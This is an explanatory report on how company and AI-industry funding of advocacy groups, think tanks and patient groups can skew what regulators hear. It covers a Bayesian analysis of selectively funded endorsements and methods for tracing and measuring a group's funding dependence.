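# Company Funding of Civil Society Groups and Its Effect on AI Governance

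## What civil society groups do in rule-making, and what capture means

A civil society group is a nonprofit, such as an advocacy group, think tank or consumer body, that speaks for people or causes, not businesses, in public policy. Governments writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) ask these groups to comment on drafts, testify and sit on panels, mostly because officials expect them to speak for someone other than the companies. Some of the money the groups need for this work comes from the firms that the rules would bind. *Company funding* is money a group receives from firms with a stake in the policies it speaks on, or from those firms' foundations. Firms also give *in-kind support*, which is help other than money, such as staff, software credits, data access or event costs.

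Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), a report from a French think tank, defines civil society more broadly to include trade unions, social movements, academics and whistleblowers. It also makes independence from the state and from business part of the definition. That is awkward for an official who has to decide whether a particular group is independent, because calling it a civil society group already implies that it is. It seems better to leave independence out of the definition and assess it for each group.

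### How a US agency takes comments on a draft rule

Most federal rules in the United States go through a procedure called notice and comment, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. First, a law gives an agency power to regulate some activity. The agency then drafts a rule, often after informal talks with companies and other interested organisations. Sometimes it first publishes an "advance notice" asking what the draft should contain, or whether there should be a rule at all. If the rule has large economic effects or raises important policy issues, a White House office may review the draft. The agency then publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons, its legal authority and a deadline for comments.

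Anyone may comment on any part of the draft rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) says the comment period is usually 30 to 60 days, but can be 180 days or more for some complex rules. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, no statute sets the length, though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. Most agencies prefer to receive comments online, where the public can read them. An agency may also hold hearings or add a second round in which people reply to each other's comments.

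The agency must then base its decision on the record, meaning the comments together with the data, expert opinions and facts it has gathered. It cannot decide by counting comments for and against. When it publishes the final rule, it must state the rule's purpose, answer the major criticisms and explain why it did not choose the alternatives. A court can strike down a rule if the agency skipped the procedure. However, an agency with "good cause", such as an emergency that threatens public safety, can issue a rule that takes effect at once, and it usually offers to change the rule later if the comments warrant it.

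The number of comments does not decide the outcome, so a single well-argued comment can matter more than a thousand form letters. Agencies have no duty to do what a commenter asks. But Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hall of Mirrors*, a study of US rule-making, that agencies often credit comments for the changes they make between the draft and final rule.

### Why officials listen to nonprofits

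Companies, nonprofits and private citizens all comment on proposed rules. The companies that would have to follow a rule usually know the most about the product, but they also have the most to gain from slanting what they tell officials. If a company says a safety test would be ruinously expensive, an official cannot easily check that claim.

Nonprofits can help the official judge the company's claims. Some, such as research groups and think tanks, have technical knowledge and no product to sell. Others have members whose interests conflict with the company's. Suppose a consumer group tells the agency that this particular test is useless. The official learns a good deal from that, because such a group would normally want more testing. If the group disagrees with the company, the official at least knows which of the company's claims to examine more closely. Bertrand and colleagues describe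 nonprofits as a possible counterweight for this reason. But the official has to judge the group's interests correctly, and may fail to if the group has a grant from the company that the official does not know about.

Officials also need knowledge that neither they nor the companies have. The Dutch tax authority introduced a fraud detection system that turned out to discriminate, and Renaissance Numérique uses the case to argue that civil society should bring in the views of the people such systems affect. Some groups also do their own technical work. The nonprofit AI Forensics investigates the algorithms that large platforms use and do not explain.

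Taking part in rule-making takes staff. Consultation questionnaires can run to dozens of pages of precise questions, and respondents rarely learn what happened to their answers. A large company can assign its lawyers to the work, but a small nonprofit has to find a grant. One possible source is a company with an interest in the subject.

### Where such groups speak on AI

Legislative hearings are the most visible place where civil society groups take part in rule-making. The House Oversight Committee held *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, a hearing on cyber incidents that involve AI, on 2 December 2026. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* quotes four witnesses, one from the security company Palo Alto Networks and three from policy nonprofits. The nonprofits disagreed, so no single group's testimony represented them all. Neil Chilson of the Abundance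 Institute pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers, while Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted mandatory safeguards for the developers of the most advanced models.

A public hearing leaves a record of who said what. In 2023 the US Senate did much of its work on AI in nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the press and the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that technology executives had extraordinary access there and that nobody outside could assess their claims. Hickok and Rotenberg speak for a nonprofit with its own stake in being heard, but their objection applies equally to nonprofits, because outsiders cannot check a group's positions against its funding if the group takes those positions in a closed meeting.

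A *consultation* is a formal invitation by an authority to comment on a draft rule, guideline or decision. The American version is called notice and comment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, for example, invites comments on a questionnaire until 15 January 2027. From December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to work through the questionnaire before they put a system into use, so the wording of the questions will shape what they look for. Nonprofits respond to consultations in writing, as the Future of Life Institute did for another draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

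Technical standards committees get less attention. They turn the general duties in a law into specifications that engineers can follow. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, does much of this work for the EU's AI Act. Nonprofits can vote in some standards work, though Renaissance Numérique warns that they may have little say over the agenda when discussions are held in private. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

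Civil society groups also sit on expert panels, such as the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Its members elected two chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a nonprofit, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. This design can balance the two sides only if the non-commercial members' interests differ from those of the companies.

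Companies also set up their own advisory councils. In October 2025, OpenAI announced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on how its products affect people's emotional health. The company, not a public authority, picks the members of such a council, and it usually picks the questions too. A seat can give a group access to the people who design a product, but it also ties the group to the company, whether or not the company pays a fee.

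Civil society groups also intervene without being asked, through lawsuits, investigations and open letters. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for the most advanced AI models.

### From conflict of interest to capture

"Conflict of interest" and "capture" mean different things, though people who argue about company money often use them interchangeably. An invented group, Fair Shortlist, helps show the difference. It speaks for people who apply for jobs through AI screening software. It has nine staff and an annual budget of $1 million, of which $400,000 comes from a company that sells such software.

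Fair Shortlist has had a *conflict of interest* since it accepted the grant, because its duty to the people it represents could clash with its interest in keeping a funder. This is true whatever the group did afterward, so the term does not imply wrongdoing.

*Funding dependence* is how much of its work a group would have to stop if a funder, or several funders with the same interest, withdrew. Without the grant, Fair Shortlist would have to lay off four people and close the telephone line on which applicants report unfair rejections, so its dependence is high. Its dependence would be just as high if the $400,000 came in equal parts from four sellers of screening software. No single gift would look large, but all four sellers might dislike the same rule and withdraw together.

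Suppose an agency proposes that outside auditors test all screening software for discrimination every year. The company comments that audits should stay voluntary. Fair Shortlist comments that they should be compulsory and attaches 200 complaints from its telephone line, some about its funder's product. The following year the two disagree again, over a rule that would let rejected applicants see their scores. Fair Shortlist is not captured, even though it still has a conflict of interest and depends on the company.

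Economists use *regulatory capture* to describe an agency coming to serve the industry it oversees. For a civil society group, *capture* is a lasting state in which the group's public positions serve its funder when the funder's interests conflict with those of the people the group represents. A single comment that suits the funder is therefore not enough, and neither is agreement on a point that benefits both the funder and those people. For example, if Fair Shortlist and the company both opposed a badly drafted rule that pushed employers back to informal interviews with no records, applicants might be better off.

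Suppose instead that the group and its funder agree on nearly everything. This can happen in two ways. The company may have chosen Fair Shortlist because the group had argued for years that software treats applicants more fairly than human recruiters do. This is *selection*, in which a funder picks groups that already agree with it, so the groups that share its views get its money even though no view changed. Or the director, with the grant up for renewal in March, may quietly drop the complaints about the funder's product and keep those about its rivals. This is *influence*, in which the money, or the hope of it, changes what a group says, stresses or leaves unsaid, even if nobody at the company asked for the change.

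Bertrand and colleagues make much the same distinction. Under their "comments-for-sale" interpretation, nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for grants. Under "comments facilitation", a firm finds groups that already share its view and gives them the means to comment. They consider facilitation more benign, but still harmful if the regulator doesn't know about the grant.

Company funding can lead to capture through influence, if a group gets into the habit of deferring to its funder. It can also do so through selection, if the money sustains a group whose sincere views serve the company at the expense of the people the group claims to represent. Those people would lose their advocate even if the group's director were honest.

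A *front group* is an organisation that a company creates or controls and presents as independent. If the software company had founded Fair Shortlist, picked its board and kept its own name off the website, Fair Shortlist would be a front group rather than a captured one, because it would never have been independent.

### Why medicine is the comparison, and where it stops

Research on company money in AI policy is young, but medicine has had a similar arrangement for decades. A *patient group* is a civil society group that represents people with a disease or users of health services. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the patient movement's first momentum to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when grassroots organisations pressed for access to life-saving drugs. Patient groups now have a formal role in many countries. They give their views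 to regulators deciding whether to approve a drug, and to the bodies that carry out health technology assessment, which means judging whether a health system should pay for a treatment and often at what price. Drug companies, whose products are under review, fund many of these groups.

Medicine is also useful to study because some of the payments are public. *Disclosure* is a statement, by the giver or the receiver, of who paid whom, how much and for what. In Europe, the drug industry's own code requires member companies to publish their payments to patient groups. The US federal register of drug company payments covers doctors and teaching hospitals but not patient groups. These partial records let researchers compare payments with the positions that recipients take. Of the 61 studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, 30 discussed conflicts of interest involving the drug industry.

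The evidence from medicine has limits even within medicine. A patient with no good treatment and a company with a new drug both want quick approval, so their agreement is little evidence of capture. Their interests differ more clearly over prices and side effects. The review also covers only Europe and North America, where patient groups have a more formal and better documented role, so its findings may not apply to other health systems.

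AI companies disagree about regulation, whereas drug companies mostly want the same things from government on prices and approval. When California debated SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Some company heads ask for rules, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September, when President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write them. A group that campaigns for regulation may therefore be doing what its funder wants, and a group that fights a bill may be going against its funder, so an official has to know what that funder wants on the specific issue to interpret the group's position. Much of the money also comes from individuals rather than companies. *Funding from AI fortunes* means gifts from founders, employees or investors whose wealth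 depends on the value of AI companies, made in their own name or through foundations. Such a donor may sincerely want strict rules and still own shares that those rules would affect, and a register of company payments would not include the gift.

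## How company funding can distort what officials hear

A company that funds civil society groups can change what officials hear without asking anyone to lie. It can choose which groups have the money to speak and influence what they say, what they work on and what they leave out. The clearest cases come from soft drinks, energy, tobacco and medicine. Bertrand and colleagues collected many of them from court filings, leaked documents and press investigations. These sources tend to turn up the worst conduct, so the cases are poor evidence of how often companies use a method, though they are good evidence that it exists.

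### Seven methods and the traces they leave

The simplest method is to fund only friendly groups. A leaked budget from the oil company Mobil's charitable foundation explains how most of its 1994 grants would benefit Mobil. One grant went to a marine research station in Bermuda, where a scientist's findings were "quite supportive of oil industry activities" and might influence regulation. Nobody at the station had to change their views. When a company uses this method, the groups it funds already held their positions before the grants, and groups with other views do not appear on its list of grants. An outsider needs the company's whole list to see this pattern, because one group's accounts will show nothing wrong.

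A company can also pay a group whose position then changes. In Cleveland, Ohio, a church leader raised concerns about a plan by the electricity company FirstEnergy, and members of the congregation marched against it. In 2016 the church received $100,000 from FirstEnergy's foundation, and the same year its leader was the first signatory of a letter supporting the plan. An American association of children's dentists had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it began calling the evidence "unclear". Public statements from before and after a grant can suggest influence, but they don't prove it, because a group can change its mind for other reasons, as Bertrand and colleagues concede about the dentists.

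A funder can steer a group's agenda by changing what it works on without changing its positions. British American Tobacco supported a liver foundation in Beijing, hoping to shift health officials' attention from smoking to problems such as hepatitis. Hepatitis is a serious disease, so everything the foundation told officials could have been true. An AI company could similarly offer Fair Shortlist, the invented group for job applicants, free software and staff for a project that helps applicants write better CVs. The group would still want compulsory audits of screening software, but it would have less time to argue for them. To detect this, someone would have to compare what the group spends its time on with what its members ask for, and its telephone log would be a good place to start.

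Company funding can also lead a group to stay silent on one subject. The charity Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, but dropped the campaign in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. An official who gets no comment from a group cannot tell whether it had no view, no time or a reason to keep quiet. The best available sign of paid silence is that a group stops speaking on a subject where it used to be active while similar groups without the grant continue. Bertrand and colleagues looked for payments for silence in US rule-making and concluded that companies more often use grants to encourage comments than to prevent them. However, their test could miss a group that comments on most of an agency's rules but skips the one that matters to its funder.

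Groups may also censor themselves in the hope of getting a grant renewed. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, lost its funding from Peabody Coal after it criticised fossil fuel interests in comments to the federal environmental regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Other groups that hear of such a case can be deterred without any company threatening them. This self-censorship leaves little evidence, most of it inside the group. Early drafts may be more critical than the published version, or criticism of the funder may decline before each renewal date and increase afterwards.

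Some companies write comments themselves and find nonprofits to sign them. In 2019 the Energy and Policy Institute, which had been investigating electricity companies' charitable giving, examined nonprofits' testimony in favour of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio power company. The files' metadata showed that a company lobbyist had created all the documents. In Florida, the state NAACP sent regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying materials of a donor, Florida Power and Light. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90%. An odd choice of subject can also reveal this practice. A Louisiana homeless shelter with a grant from AT&T's foundation, for example, wrote in support of a merger between AT&T and T-Mobile. Shared wording is becoming less useful as a test because a company can now have a language model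 rewrite a template differently for every signatory.

The last method is to create or control a front group. The Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group led by a University of Colorado professor, came close to being one. It mainly blamed obesity on lack of exercise. Around the time Coca-Cola gave it $1.5 million, a senior Coca-Cola executive suggested content for its website, advised on the choice of its leaders and edited its mission statement. The group closed after emails about this involvement became public. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin, 2024) reports that drug companies sometimes provide the first funding for new patient groups when they have a product to launch. Such a grant does not create a front group unless the company also gains control, so it helps to check who appoints the board, who can edit the group's statements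 and whether the group existed before the policy dispute began.

### How patient groups describe the pressure

People who work in funded groups can describe some of the methods that leave few documents. For *'Lines in the sand'*, Parker, Grundy and colleagues interviewed 27 staff and board members from 23 Australian patient groups in 2017 and 2018. About two-thirds of the interviewees came from groups that received drug company money. Some had clearly felt pressure. One group produced and promoted an information pack at a funder's request, though its chief executive did not think this was the best use of the group's time. Another participant said a company had tried to control the content of an education seminar, and an editor recalled a company representative trying to stop a story.

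Others saw no risk. Some reasoned that their group was of no commercial use to a company because it had no power over what doctors prescribe and little over which drugs the government subsidises. One board member was happy for a company to pay for a doctor to present its drug trial at the group's conference, since she saw the talk as science, not marketing. Parker and colleagues are sceptical of this confidence. Doctors also tend to believe they can resist company influence, yet gifts from drug companies can affect what they prescribe.

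Many participants thought their group's willingness to take money from several companies showed that it was independent, because it could not then be any one company's mouthpiece. Having several funders is a reasonable protection against a company that wants its own drug promoted over a rival's, but it does little when all the funders want the same thing, such as a higher price for new drugs.

The interviews also show how ordinary these arrangements can be. One heavily funded group had no written policy on dealing with companies. It passed on company information about drugs awaiting a government decision and encouraged its members to make supporting submissions, but it refused to endorse a drug still in mid-stage trials because that "didn't sit right". The members may have been sincere in their submissions, but an official reading them would not have known that a company had started the process.

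Parker and colleagues acknowledge that senior staff have a reason to present their groups as independent. Staff are therefore more convincing when they report pressure than when they say there was none.

### Why honest endorsements can mislead

Companies' choice of which groups to fund can mislead an official even if no group changes its view, drops a subject or signs someone else's letter.

An agency is considering a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad for the public. An independent group endorses a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, since groups make mistakes. The official hears one endorsement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the proposal is good:

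(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that a company wants the proposal to pass. It privately asks ten such groups for their views, finds one that sincerely agrees and pays for that group to comment. The other nine cannot afford to comment and stay silent. The endorsement is just as honest as before, but what matters now is how likely the company was to find at least one supporter. If the proposal is good, that probability is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If the proposal is bad, all ten groups decline with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the company finds a supporter with probability 0.972. It would nearly always succeed either way, and the endorsement therefore tells the official almost nothing:

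(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.972) ≈ 0.51

Three endorsements from groups that spoke unprompted would be strong evidence that a proposal is good. All three would endorse a good proposal with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a bad one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the probability that the proposal is good is 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 0.95. The evidence is weaker if the company searched ten groups for three supporters. With a bad proposal, the probabilities that none, one or two of the ten agree are 0.0282, 0.1211 and 0.2335, which leaves a probability of 0.617 that at least three do. The company is almost certain to find three supporters for a good proposal, so the probability that the proposal is good is 1 / 1.617 ≈ 0.62.

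The size of the search makes a large difference:

| Groups the company asked | Right belief after one endorsement | Right belief after three endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | not possible |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

These figures assume that the groups judge the proposal separately, that the company wants it whether or not it is good for the public, and that the official hears from nobody else. The first assumption is generous to the groups. If they read the same reports and hire from the same places, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and three endorsements will be worth less than 0.95 even with no company involved.

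The silent groups matter as much as the paid ones. If all ten had commented, and three had supported the proposal while seven had not, the official should have put the probability that it was good at about 0.003, because a good proposal would hardly ever get so little support. The same three honest opinions could leave an official almost sure that the proposal is good if they seemed unprompted, or almost sure that it is bad if the other seven groups could also afford to comment.

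### When paid comments do less harm

Bertrand and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in a working-paper version of their study. In that model, too, a firm can cause harm by subsidising comments only from groups that favour it, even if no group distorts its position. Their model deals with losses to society as a whole, while the example above follows only one official's belief. An official could be badly misled and still make the right decision, for instance if other evidence settled the matter.

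In the model, the losses are less of a concern under some conditions, and disclosure can reduce them under others. The ten-group example suggests that one such condition might be an overlap between the company's interests and the public's. If the company backed good proposals twice as often as bad ones, the right belief after one paid endorsement would be about 0.67, not far below the 0.73 for an unprompted one. But the paid group's endorsement would add very little to the evidence from the company's own support.

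Competition between funders also helps. Suppose a rival company searches the same ten groups for one that will oppose the proposal, and every group that does not endorse it is willing to oppose it. An official who hears one group on each side and assumes that neither was prompted will put the probability at 0.43, when it should be 0.48. That error is much smaller than putting it at 0.73 when it should be 0.51. AI policy sometimes has this kind of competition, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic took different views of California's SB 1047. Competition does not correct the error when the companies all want the same answer and the people affected have no wealthy ally.

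Disclosure can correct the official's belief if it gives enough detail. Companies appear to know that disclosure matters. In a leaked email about grantees who would defend its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive stressed "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information. But in the example, an official who learns only that a company paid the group does not know whether the company asked one group or twenty, so the right belief could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.50. Disclosure also doesn't tell the official what groups that never had the money to comment think. It could even lead the official to discount a comment too much, if the group had planned to submit it anyway and the grant paid for something else.

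### What the money makes possible

The main argument for company money is that many groups would not be heard without it. Alan (a pseudonym), a chief executive in the Australian interviews, said that in an ideal world his group would do its work without reference to drug company funders, but that other funding was hard to get. Emily (also a pseudonym), who ran a small group for a little-known disease, found that people who had never heard of the disease saw no reason to give. Without company money, groups like hers may have to close. Hennessy and colleagues, who criticize the practice, accept that patient groups often badly need the money, which pays for things such as training, research and information for patients.

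A group and its funder can also want the same thing, in medicine and elsewhere. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works to improve access to housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The following year both objected to a draft rule on mortgage lending, partly because of its effect on people who could not afford a large down payment. The bank had an obvious commercial interest in looser rules, but Greenlining's argument was also what one would expect from a group with its mission. Bertrand and colleagues, who describe the case, say they do not mean to allege deception.

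In an article for the online publication ProMarket, Bertrand and colleagues give two reasons for not banning such grants. An intention to influence policy would be hard to prove, and regulators may learn something useful from a company's ability to build a broad coalition. The ten-group example partly supports the second reason. If the company asked all ten groups, the proposal would almost certainly be good if all of them agreed and almost certainly be bad if only one did. But the official could draw either conclusion only by knowing how many groups the company had asked and how many had agreed.

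Companies do not fund groups according to who most needs a hearing, which weakens the argument about participation. Hennessy and colleagues point to evidence that drug companies favour groups for commercially promising conditions, and they worry that this drowns out other patients. Similarly, sellers of screening software might sponsor a group for job applicants, but probably not one that opposes employers using such software at all.

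How a company gives money therefore matters as well as how much it gives. If a company chooses Fair Shortlist before knowing its view, and pays it to study a proposal and publish whatever it concludes, an endorsement is still worth 0.73 in the example, provided the group does not slant its answer to please the funder. The official also hears if the group opposes the proposal. If the company instead waits to learn the group's view and pays only if it is favourable, the official learns much less, even though the group receives the same amount.

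## Tracing who pays a group and measuring its dependence

An official reading Fair Shortlist's comment on compulsory audits needs to know which companies pay the group and how much of its work would stop if they withdrew. Groups and companies both leave records of these payments, and researchers who have searched such records in medicine know fairly well what they omit. The records rarely yield an exact figure for a group's dependence, but a range is often enough to judge whether the group could risk annoying its funders.

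### How common the money is, and how often groups admit to it

In *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020) searched for all studies up to January 2018 of drug and device company funding of patient groups, and found 26. Fifteen of these measured the share of groups that took such funding, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 83%. The lowest came from a questionnaire answered by 61 Australian rare disease groups, and the highest from the websites and annual reports of 104 large American groups. Fabbri and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, so they gave no average, and they rated the estimates as low-quality evidence.

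Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019), in *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of them the same ones. The median share of groups with industry money was 62% in five questionnaire surveys and 75% in five studies of groups' websites. The website figure is probably higher because those studies covered different groups, including the 104 large American ones. Groups often leave funders off their websites, which would tend to lower that figure.

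Matthew McCoy's team chose those 104 groups because each had revenue of at least $7.5 million a year. According to Penn Medicine, where McCoy worked, 86 of them reported industry money and only one said plainly that it took none. Most of the rest gave no information about their donors. Another American study from 2017, led by Susannah Rose, surveyed groups of all sizes. Cleveland Clinic (2017), Rose's institution, reports that 289 of 439 groups replied and that 67% received money from for-profit companies. KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma* attributes part of the gap between the two studies to McCoy's choice of large groups.

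Groups seldom disclosed their industry funding. Fabbri and colleagues combined four studies, published between 2008 and 2012, from Australia, Italy, the UK and the US. Each study used company records to identify groups with industry funding, then checked whether the groups disclosed it on their websites. Only 175 of 642 groups (27%) did, and the rates in the four studies ranged from 25% to 32%. Khabsa and colleagues found a median of 29% across five studies.

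Disclosure may have improved since then. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) checked the websites of 74 groups in June 2024. Of the 62 that had told a government agency about their company ties, 17 named no company sponsor online. That share is much smaller than the roughly three-quarters that named none in the older studies, but these groups had already had to declare their ties, so they had less reason to hide them.

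### Where to look, and what each record leaves out

The group's own website and annual accounts are the quickest place to start. They may name sponsors but rarely show how much the group depends on them. In the older website studies, at most 6% of funded groups gave an amount and at most 2% gave the share of their income it made up. Of the 48 Canadian groups that listed company sponsors in 2024, only three published enough for Lexchin to estimate a total. Some used labels such as "main partner" without giving a sum.

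Official accounts give more reliable totals but are often no better at identifying funders. UK charities with an income above £25,000 must file annual accounts, but *Under-reported relationship* (Ozieranski, Csanádi and colleagues, 2020) found no specific rule requiring them to name their funders. One reason for the lack of a rule was a worry that donors would give less if they lost their anonymity. Registered Polish groups must also file financial reports, but these don't have to identify donors.

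Most American nonprofits above a certain size file a yearly Form 990, which anyone can read. It shows a group's income, main spending and directors, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names. *Food industry donations to patient advocacy organisations focussed on non-communicable diseases* (Del Giudice, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) still used these forms to trace $10.7 million from nine food and drink companies between 2000 and 2018. The forms can appear a year or more after the money moved, which is too late for a 60-day comment period.

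Where companies list their payments, researchers can trace funding even if a group doesn't name its donors. *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* (Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues, 2020) draws on 1,337 payment reports from a central database run by the country's drug industry. Poland has no such database, so *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland* (Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2024) relies on 208 reports collected from individual companies' websites. The industry code requires companies to keep each report online for only three years, so a missing report could mean that the company paid nobody, never published a report or had taken it down.

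Companies also file payments in the wrong place. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, found £22.6 million in payments for 2020, including £4.6 million in a separate database meant for hospitals and other healthcare organisations. A search of the companies' own websites would have missed that fifth of the money, along with payments from companies not covered by the industry code, such as Vertex, which makes drugs for cystic fibrosis. The American federal payments register leaves out patient groups, and no industry code covers payments to them either, as Rickard, Carmel and Ozieranski note in *Comparing pharmaceutical company payments in the four UK countries* (2023).

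Foundation grant lists identify some of a group's funders. American private foundations, including those set up by companies, must list their grants on their tax forms. These lists would show a gift from a company's foundation but not one from its marketing budget. They also don't connect a donor to a group when the money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that a donor pays into and later recommends grants from. The charity's tax form names the recipients but not the donor behind each grant.

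Lobbying and campaign registers show political activity that a group may describe in its accounts only as "education". An American lobbying report lists the client, the subjects and the amount spent, but it generally doesn't show where a nonprofit client got its money. Campaign finance reports list a political committee's donors. If one of them is another nonprofit, the official then has to find out who funds that nonprofit.

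Intermediaries can hide company funding in all of these records. A company may pay a public relations firm that then works for a group, or fund an umbrella body that passes money on to its members. The Polish Coalition of Oncological Patients, an umbrella body for 44 cancer groups, had 21 company funders in the data that Makowska and colleagues collected. A member that received a grant from the coalition could truthfully report no company money. *A hidden web of policy influence*, a study of informal cross-party groups in the UK Parliament, worked around this by looking for the parliamentary groups' drug company funders and also for supporters that were themselves patient groups with drug company money.

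An official can apply the same two-step search to people. Patient and consumer members of the US drug regulator's advisory committees seldom have direct financial ties to companies, according to the 2026 study *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. The greater concern is their affiliation with advocacy groups that have such ties.

In-kind support is harder to trace because nobody may have recorded its value. The European drug industry's code lets companies describe such help instead of valuing it. Gentilini and Parvanova had to leave out two in-kind payments that companies had recorded at zero. An official may have to ask the group to learn of such help.

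### Matching the records against each other

Ozieranski and colleagues compared drug companies' published payments to 425 UK patient groups from 2012 to 2016 with the groups' annual accounts. The companies reported 4,316 payments worth £54.1 million, while the groups reported 1,661 worth £33.0 million. The companies reported 160% more payments and 64% more money. The paper describes the companies' totals as 259.8% and 163.7% "greater", but those figures are these totals as percentages of the groups' totals. More than half of the groups (225) mentioned no drug company payments.

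The companies' records had gaps too. Of the 87 companies, 24 appeared only in the groups' accounts, even though all of them had signed up to a code that required disclosure. Some mismatches have innocent causes: a group may record a payment in a different year from the company, or pass part of it to a partner. But in this period the code also required a written contract for each payment, so the two sides should have agreed on the basic facts.

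A link here means that a given company paid a given group at least once. The companies' reports showed 1,101 links and the accounts showed 626, with 428 in both, for a total of 1,299 different links. A search of the companies' reports alone would have found 85% of them, and a search of the accounts alone 48%.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many links neither side reported. The groups' accounts included 39% of the links that companies had reported. If they included 39% of all links, the total would be about 1,610, and about 310 would be missing from both sets of records. The true number is probably higher, because Ozieranski and colleagues looked only at groups that companies had named. Large gifts are also more likely than small ones to appear in both sets of records, which makes the records look more complete than they are.

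Lexchin's Canadian study used three sources and shows how much the answer for a single group can depend on the source. Companies provided 60.9% of the Eczema Society of Canada's income according to the society's website, 11.2% according to the companies' websites and 5.6% according to the society's declarations to the agency that advises public drug plans on which drugs to pay for.

Most of the difference comes from what each source covers. The agency asks only about companies with an interest in the drug under review, and the society declared one such company. That payment fell in the top band, "$50,000+", which Lexchin counted as exactly $50,000. The five companies that published figures reported $100,000. The society's website listed 13 company sponsors and suggested company funding of about $544,000, out of an annual income of $894,000. The website's figure is probably the most accurate,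 because no other source covered all the sponsors.

However, the highest figure is not always the best. For the Canadian Breast Cancer Network, company funding was 79.0% of income according to the agency declarations and 11.1% according to the companies' websites. The declarations could include gifts from more than one year, but Lexchin divided them by a single year's income. The websites' figure left out every company that published nothing. The true share is probably between the two.

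An official can avoid some of these errors by recording each payment in one list, with the giver, the original source of the money, the date, the amount and the document that proves it. Lexchin counted a parent company and its subsidiary as one funder, which prevents a company from looking like several. A payment that both the giver and the group report should count once. Payments that only one of them reports stay on the list, and the official can ask the group about each one.

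Suppose Fair Shortlist's accounts show an income of $1 million, including $400,000 in "corporate grants". The software company's annual report lists $150,000 of this, and its foundation's tax form lists the other $250,000. The company also lent the group an engineer, which would have cost $50,000. This help should be counted in both the company's support and the group's total resources, so the confirmed share is $450,000 out of $1.05 million, or 43%. Another $80,000 of the group's income came through a donor-advised fund. If that money came from a donor who shares the company's interest, the share would be 50%. The official can report a range of 43% to 50% and explain that identifying the fund's donor would narrow it.

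### Measuring how much the money matters

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of a group's income that comes from companies. The dollar amount alone is a poor measure. Among the 59 large American groups that published amounts in McCoy's study, 23 received at least $1 million a year from industry, but according to Fabbri and colleagues' summary of the same study, only 11 of the 59 got 10% or more of their income from industry.

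Most patient groups with available figures get a fairly small share of their funding from industry, but a few get nearly all of it there. Lexchin used the agency declarations to estimate the share for 27 Canadian groups with audited accounts. The median was 5.9%, but for a quarter of the groups the share was about 28% or more. Gentilini and colleagues also conclude in their review that most groups do not depend financially on industry. Hennessy and colleagues report that the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations got 98% of its 2022 funding from industry. The American Pain Foundation got 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies, and it closed in 2012 after a US Senate committee asked about its ties to opioid makers.

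Anyone who uses published funding shares has to check what they are shares of. Fabbri and colleagues list a median "proportion of funding" of 45% for Rose's survey, next to other studies' shares of income. In the same table, the middle half of the groups ran from 0% to 100%. If these were shares of income, at least a quarter of the groups would have got all their income from companies. But Rose's team found that only about 12% of groups got more than half their funding from industry, so the two sets of figures cannot both be shares of income.

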